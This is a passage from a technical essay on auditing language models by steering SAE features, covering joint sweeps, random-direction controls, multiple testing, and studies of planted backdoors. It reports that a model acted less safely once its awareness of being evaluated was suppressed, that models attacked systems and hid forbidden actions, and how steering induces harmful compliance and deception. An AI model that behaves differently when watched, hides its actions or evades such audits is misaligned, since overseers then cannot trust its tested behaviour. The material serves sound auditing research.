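| One feature suppressed, similar total size | 1 of 90 | 1.1% | 0.2% to 6.0% |
| Random directions, similar total size | 6 of 2,400 | 0.25% | 0.11% to 0.54% |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 | 0% | 0% to 1.1% |

They read the responses and judged the seven joint cases genuine, while five of the six random ones were ordinary abbreviations, parentheses or loops. On the recipe prompt alone, the counts were 4 of 12 and 2 of 400. Size alone therefore does not explain this kind of failure.

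The comparison provides less evidence about the amount of damage. The standard detector flagged 8.5% of the random-direction responses, 4.2% of the joint-suppression responses, and 8.3% to 54.2% of the responses for the five other sets of features. The rule for recognising codes also includes a specific abbreviation from the joint condition's output, which suggests that the researchers wrote the rule after seeing that output. This favours the joint condition, so a count on fresh responses would be stronger evidence. The intervals for joint and single suppression overlap, so the evidence that the three features interact is weaker than the evidence that joint suppression differs from suppressing random directions.

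The other two models give more direct evidence that joint changes to the features break more responses than random directions do. On practical tasks in Gemma, joint amplification broke 58.3% of the responses, while random directions of equal size broke 1.7%. In Llama, joint suppression broke 20.8% and random directions broke none, but a change of equal size to a single feature broke 12.5% and reduced diversity by a similar amount. Much of the joint effect in Llama may therefore come from the size of the change.

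The models also differed in which side of zero mattered. The joint damage was clearest under suppression in Qwen and under amplification in Gemma, and it appeared on both sides in Llama. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's rule for predicting the side was right for one of the three models, so a sweep should cover both sides.

Random directions can do harm, as the 8.5% shows. One or two may be unrepresentative, so it is best to draw at least 20 and report the spread between them. Sets of unrelated real features are a useful second control, because the model may be more sensitive to directions it uses than to random ones.

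### Joint sweeps

A joint sweep varies several strengths at once, as a sensitivity analysis does. For three features that are either suppressed or not, it needs only eight settings. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried all the combinations in some form, though they describe the results for pairs only in words. Suppressing most pairs left the recipes and tyre instructions readable, but suppressing any pair broke the engine explanation.

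In idealised form, the recipe breaks only if all three features are suppressed, and the engine explanation breaks if at least two are. If each suppression is applied with probability 1/2, the indices of each feature are:

| Task | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe (all three) | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Engine explanation (at least two) | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Single-feature sweeps at this strength would show no effect on either task. But at twice the strength, each feature on its own breaks the engine explanation, so a sweep with a wider range would have shown the effect. The interaction on that task may reflect only the total size of the change.

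Adding features or strengths soon makes the number of settings the main problem. The table uses five strengths per feature, including zero, and $N=500$ for the two-matrix design.

| Design | Settings, 3 features | Settings, 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 13 | 41 |
| Every pair as well | 61 | 761 |
| Every combination | 125 | 9.8 million |
| Two-matrix design | 2,500 | 6,000 |

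For three features, testing every combination takes fewer responses than estimating the indices by sampling. For ten, the two-matrix design is the only one of the four that covers interactions of every order with a feasible number of responses, but it still needs 300,000 (6,000 settings with 50 responses each), compared with 2,050 for single-feature sweeps. A joint sweep therefore makes sense mainly for a short list of features identified by single sweeps or a variance-based ranking.

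The analyst also has to keep the total change small enough that the text stays coherent. Ten perpendicular directions, each added at 0.3 of the activation's length, produce a total change of 0.95 of that length. Lowering each maximum to 0.1 would reduce the total to 0.32, but the sweep would then miss a feature that affects behaviour only above 0.25. Fixing the total instead would make the strengths depend on one another, so the variance would no longer divide cleanly among the features.

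A better solution is to leave each feature at zero in 80% of the settings and draw its strength at random in the rest. On average, two of the ten features are then active, with a combined length of at most 0.42, and the strengths remain independent. However, this method covers larger combinations poorly. A given pair is active together in about 20 of 500 settings, but a given set of three in only about four.

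The analyst can add two or three random directions to the same design as extra "features". Their total indices show how much of the variance comes from pushing the model in any direction. A real feature's total index should be clearly higher than theirs before the analyst attributes it to what the feature represents.

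## Judging whether a sweep has found a latent unsafe behaviour

Suppose a model passes every safety test but gives harmful advice when an auditor amplifies one of its features. This evidence comes only from the modified model, so the unmodified model may not have a latent unsafe behaviour, meaning one that it can produce but does not show in ordinary testing.

Her conclusion may be only that the model has the knowledge and skill to give such advice, or also that some ordinary input would make the unmodified model give it, so users could encounter it after release. A sweep is much better evidence that the model has the skill than that such an input exists.

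### The case for the inference

A steering direction is a fixed list of a few thousand numbers, added in the same way at every token. It has no room for a working program, so if a steered model writes competent malicious code, the competence must come from the model's weights. This is expected of most chat models, which learned a great deal about harmful subjects before refusal training.

The practical argument for a sweep is that it can find a behaviour without the input that triggers it. A backdoor, for example, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, there are about $3\times10^{15}$ possibilities, too many to try. But if the trigger works by activating some feature, the auditor can amplify that feature directly.

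A model may also behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes Anthropic's report that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in its standard safety tests. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated, unsafe behaviour increased, reaching 8% in one trial.

Suppressing evaluation awareness is easier to justify than most steering. In real use the model usually has no reason to think it is being tested, so the steered model may be closer to the deployed one than the unsteered model. But the 8% is informative only when compared with results from other steering vectors of the same size, because steering can cause unsafe behaviour just by disturbing the model.

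### Unsafe output from random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, measured how often this happens. They steered each model's middle layer in 1,000 random directions and tested it on 100 harmful requests, all of which the unsteered models refused. A judge model counted incoherent responses as safe. Llama-3.1-8B complied in 4.6% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.8%. The steering left Llama's general knowledge largely intact, since its accuracy on the MMLU test fell by less than 1%.

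They also steered Llama with 1,000 SAE features, and the compliance rate was 4.6%, the same as with random directions. The equal rates are only weak evidence that the features did no more than random directions, because the two tests used different layers. They applied the features at layer 19, and random steering works less well at late layers than at middle ones. In a separate test on a single request, with the same layer and strength for both, steering with features gave a compliance rate 1 to 4 percentage points higher than steering with random directions.

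Korznikov and colleagues describe most SAE features as dangerous because 817 of the 1,000 tested made the model comply with at least one request. This count is less alarming than it sounds, because each feature was tried on 100 requests. If every feature had an independent 4.6% chance of success on each request, about 991 would succeed at least once and 490 at least five times. The study gives the number that succeeded at least five times as 353 in one place and 668 in another.

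One feature did stand out, making the model comply with 35 of the 100 requests. Its label refers to modal verbs, which express possibility, so amplifying it is more likely to interfere with refusal than to reveal a hidden tendency in Llama to cause harm when modal verbs appear. The harmful features had almost no overlap with a known refusal direction, so they do not work by simply subtracting it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that they disturb earlier steps in which the model forms its refusal.

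Compliance with harmful requests is especially likely to be a false positive. The model already has the knowledge to comply, and only its refusal training stops it, so many kinds of disturbance can make it comply. A more specific result, such as the same unusual sentence on unrelated prompts, is harder to explain as an accident.

The side effects of steering can also make a model look safer than it is. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested directions built by contrasting examples with and without a behaviour. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%.

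### States that no prompt produces

Mishra and colleagues object on more theoretical grounds that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. There are finitely many prompts up to a given maximum length, and each produces one activation at a given layer and position, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. They prove that adding a steering direction to one of these points almost surely doesn't land exactly on another, both for random directions and for directions calculated from the difference between two sets of prompts. They also show that if a direction is deliberately chosen to produce a match at one token, the steered run and the run it matches almost surely diverge at the next.

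The theorem is correct under its assumptions but has little bearing on behaviour, because it is only about whether a prompt can reproduce the model's internal state exactly. Even a change too small to alter a single word of the output would put the model in a state that no prompt produces. An auditor needs to know whether some prompt brings the model close enough to behave in the same way, and Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work.

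Their experiments are more informative. In three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, they tried to recover the prompt from its activations, one token at a time. This always worked with normal activations. Steered activations matched no token. The nearest tokens were usually those of the original prompt, and the unsteered model gave its normal response to that prompt.

They also gave a model up to 64 examples of compliance before a harmful request. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones, so text and steering led to similar behaviour through different internal states. This weakens the objection, since an auditor wants to know about the behaviour, not the exact state behind it.

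They then compared steering with one simple attack that works only through text, on 572 harmful requests.

| Models | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary chat models | 4% to 56% | 77% to 99.7% | 98% to 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, hardened | 0% | 0% | 91% |

The hardened model had undergone latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely even when someone disturbs its activations. In this model, success under steering clearly did not predict success for a text attack. But only one text attack failed, and another might have worked. In the other six models, steering and text both succeeded, so the sweep's warning would have been right. The scores come from phrase matching, a crude measure of compliance.

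The inference also matters less for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can steer these models themselves. Unsafe behaviour under steering is then a risk even if no prompt produces it.

### Models with planted behaviours

With an ordinary model, nobody knows whether the latent behaviour exists, so researchers can't check a sweep's result. They can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in a model and then testing whether steering finds it.

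In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted seven backdoors in copies of Qwen3-8B. They ran each backdoored copy and the clean original on the same 100 triggered prompts and listed the ten SAE features whose activity differed most between the two models. Across the lists for three of the backdoors, five features appeared at least twice. The researchers tested these five on all seven backdoors by amplifying each feature on prompts without the trigger and suppressing it on prompts with the trigger.

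For the feature that most often produced each behaviour under amplification, the table shows how much suppressing it reduced the triggered behaviour. The first three backdoors are the ones used to choose the features.

| Planted behaviour | Rate when amplified, no trigger | Reduction when suppressed, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 72% | 56% |
| Printing a threatening phrase | 98% | 97% |
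| Answering only if given a password | 100% | 0% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 39% | 100% |
| Harmful advice if the prompt names a certain country | 78% | 14% |
| Wrong sentiment label (planted by fine-tuning) | 91% | 4% |
| Wrong sentiment label (planted by editing weights) | 30% | 42% |

The threatening phrase is the most convincing result. A disturbed model is very unlikely to print that exact phrase by accident, and suppressing the feature nearly eliminated the phrase when the trigger was present. An auditor who amplified this feature would have found the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

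The country and fine-tuned sentiment results are much weaker evidence. Amplifying the feature produced the behaviour on most prompts, but suppressing it hardly affected the behaviour when the trigger was present. The trigger therefore seems to work mainly through something other than this feature, and amplification may have produced the same output through a different mechanism. A clean model might also give harmful advice or wrong labels if steered hard enough. The main experiments don't include tests of random directions or of the same amplification in a clean model, so they don't show how often a sweep would raise a false alarm.

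The password case is the reverse of the other cases, because the locked model refuses to answer until it receives the password, and amplification made it answer without the password. This result is useful to an auditor who suspects that a model is hiding an ability. It also needs less interpretation than the other results, since a correct answer shows that the model has the ability, however the auditor obtained the answer.

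One of the comparison methods is closer to a real audit, in which nobody has examples of the trigger. It derives a direction from 50 yes-or-no questions that contrast aligned with misaligned answers and don't mention a backdoor. Steering along this direction produced the country-specific harmful advice on 99% of prompts and both kinds of wrong sentiment label on 100%, but subtracting it reduced the triggered sentiment errors by only 1% to 4%. A direction for general misbehaviour probably makes a model give wrong answers whether or not it has a backdoor.

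Comparing a model before and after training can also help with behaviour that nobody planted. Fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Mahmoud and colleagues took their comparison method from a 2025 study by Miles Wang and colleagues, which concluded that features for particular personas control this wider misbehaviour. The fine-tuned model misbehaves without steering, so researchers can test suppressing a feature in that model as well as amplifying it in the original.

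Steering can also fail to find a planted behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined two backdoors that make a model switch language, one to French and one to German. In the 8-billion-parameter model, individual SAE features often distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Only a few features produced French when steered, and steering produced German in at most 1% of responses. An auditor relying on those steering runs would have missed the German backdoor, even though SAE features detected its trigger.

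### Checks on a positive result

When a sweep produces unsafe output, several checks help to decide whether it reflects the unmodified model.

| Check | Result that supports a latent behaviour | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of matched size | The feature has a much larger effect than any of them | The feature may disturb refusal more than random directions do |
| Strengths the feature reaches on ordinary text | The behaviour appears within that range | Features that normally accompany it may be missing |
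| Ordinary inputs that activate the feature | The unsteered model shows the behaviour on some of them | A search that finds nothing may have missed the trigger |
| Suppression where the behaviour occurs naturally | The behaviour becomes rarer | The feature may affect only the final wording |
| New prompts | The effect is about as large as before | The same side effect may occur on the new prompts |

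The auditor can search for ordinary prompts that produce the unsafe behaviour without steering. She can start with the texts that activate the feature most strongly, write prompts like them, and run the model normally. If the model behaves unsafely on one of these prompts, she has observed the behaviour directly and no longer needs to infer it.

This works less well for some features. *LLM Forensics* distinguishes features that detect the trigger, features that pass its effect on, and features late in the network that reflect the chosen output language. A sweep for German output might find one of the late features. The texts that activate it would probably be ordinary German texts, which would reveal nothing about the trigger.

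Staying within the natural range of strengths removes many false positives. In the single-request test by Korznikov and colleagues, SAE features produced compliance in 1% of cases at 0.75 times the average activation length and in 0.2% at 0.5 times. The natural limit differs between features, so the auditor needs to record each feature's largest activation on a broad sample of text. She should be more cautious about behaviour that appears only above that limit.

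A suppression test can give a misleading negative result. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small's name-completion task and found features that responded strongly to particular names. The model's preference for the right name normally averaged 3.73 logits, and removing one of these features lowered it by 0.7. With fifteen removed together, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. If the behaviour continues after a feature is suppressed, other features may be compensating, so the auditor should try removing related features together before dismissing the original finding.

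The auditor has to repeat the steering on new prompts, not just check that the feature is active on them. When Munigety reworded the prompts or changed the names, the features' effect on the output fell substantially, while their activity held up better. The new prompts should differ in wording and subject, since a set written from the same template may share whatever produced the original effect.

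A further check is to run the same sweep on a similar model known not to have the behaviour, such as a version from before a suspicious round of fine-tuning. If amplification produces the behaviour equally often in both models, the result gives little evidence about what the fine-tuning added.

If she can do none of this, she can still report what the model outputs when she amplifies a particular feature to a given strength. The result may be worth investigating, but it does not show that users will ever see the behaviour.

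### Testing thousands of features

A sweep over a large dictionary will produce striking results by chance. Suppose that steering in an arbitrary direction makes 4.6% of responses unsafe, the rate for Llama with random directions. An auditor tests each feature on 100 requests and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm across the sweep. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of features to set the significance threshold for each one.

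| Features tested | Unsafe responses needed, out of 100 | Chance of detecting a true rate of 10% | Chance of detecting a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 68% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 12 | 30% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 4% | 87% |
| 16,384 | 18 | 1% | 73% |

The correction makes features with large effects only slightly harder to detect, but it hides features with moderate effects. A feature that doubles the background rate would almost never pass in a sweep of 1,000.

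Testing in two stages works better. The auditor screens all the features with a few responses each, takes the 20 most promising, and tests them again on new requests. She then needs to correct for only 20 tests and can collect many more responses for each feature. The screening responses must not count in the second test.

The table assumes that every direction has the same background rate, but some random directions disturb refusal more than others, so more than 5% of sweeps would produce a false alarm at these thresholds. It is safer to run the same two stages on an equally large set of random directions and compare the best features with the best random directions. Comparing the best of 1,000 features with the average random direction would make almost any dictionary look dangerous.

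### What a sweep can miss

A sweep that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, partly because a behaviour may need several features at once. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs, too many to test. A short list of 40 features has only 780 pairs, but it has to include both of the features that together produce the behaviour, and each might have no effect by itself. A variance-based ranking computed by removing features can help only if both features are active on the prompts under study.

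The dictionary may also lack the relevant feature. SAE training favours patterns common in ordinary text, where a planted trigger may never appear. Mahmoud and colleagues list the quality of the SAE and the layers it covers among the limits of their method. Their five features were less effective against the backdoor planted by editing weights than against most of the others, perhaps because that backdoor works through a different mechanism.

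The number of responses also limits what a sweep can show. If none of 120 responses to a steered model is unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.

A direction that accurately detects a behaviour may still fail to produce it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) studied deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated directions from contrasting examples instead of using SAE features, and defined a strength of 1 as the average difference between examples with and without the behaviour. They steered five neighbouring layers at strengths from −2 to +2.

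They measured the effects in two ways. First, they steered the model while it read a transcript and asked it whether the behaviour was present. Second, they had the steered model write its own response, which a judge model scored from 1 to 10. Each judge score was an average over 24 responses.

The two measures often disagreed. On conversations unlike the training examples, steering towards high stakes at strength 2 moved the model's judgement of transcripts by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes ones, but the judged score of the model's own responses rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For deception, the judged score moved by at most 1.4 points from a baseline of 2.1 on one set of scenarios. On another set, in which the model played characters with a reason to lie, it already scored 6.7 without steering.

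The model could therefore produce deceptive text in response to an ordinary prompt, but steering towards deception produced hardly any on other prompts. A sweep on the wrong prompts would have missed this behaviour. The study might also have missed moderate effects, because it used only 24 responses per setting and a judge that nobody had checked against human ratings.

Sycophancy gave the opposite error. On arithmetic questions, one direction raised the judged sycophancy score from about 1 to 9.4 at strength 1. But coherence fell from 9.2 at strength 0.5 to 4.2 at strength 1, where the model also became less likely to judge a transcript sycophantic. Sycophancy here meant repeating a user's false claim, so a damaged model that copied from its prompt could score as sycophantic.

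Bajwa and Poesio tested only whether steering can induce a behaviour, because all their test prompts came from examples that lacked the behaviour. They point out that safety work more often needs to suppress a behaviour, and that the effects of suppression may not mirror those of amplification.

### What auditors use these tools for

AI companies now do several kinds of safety work with methods that read a model's internal activity. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's shift from trying to explain networks completely to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two main applications are monitoring for misalignment that the model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it occurs. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*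 (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025).

Lindsey gives two reasons why this work has become more urgent. Newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what influenced them. Both applications start from activity or behaviour that has occurred, so they are easier to justify than a sweep for behaviour nobody has seen.

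Some newer tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. AI agents given the tool also did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents with other tools.

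The translations sometimes contain false statements about the text the model was reading, and Munigety notes that further training did not make these errors less frequent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompt. Lindsey sees a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity.
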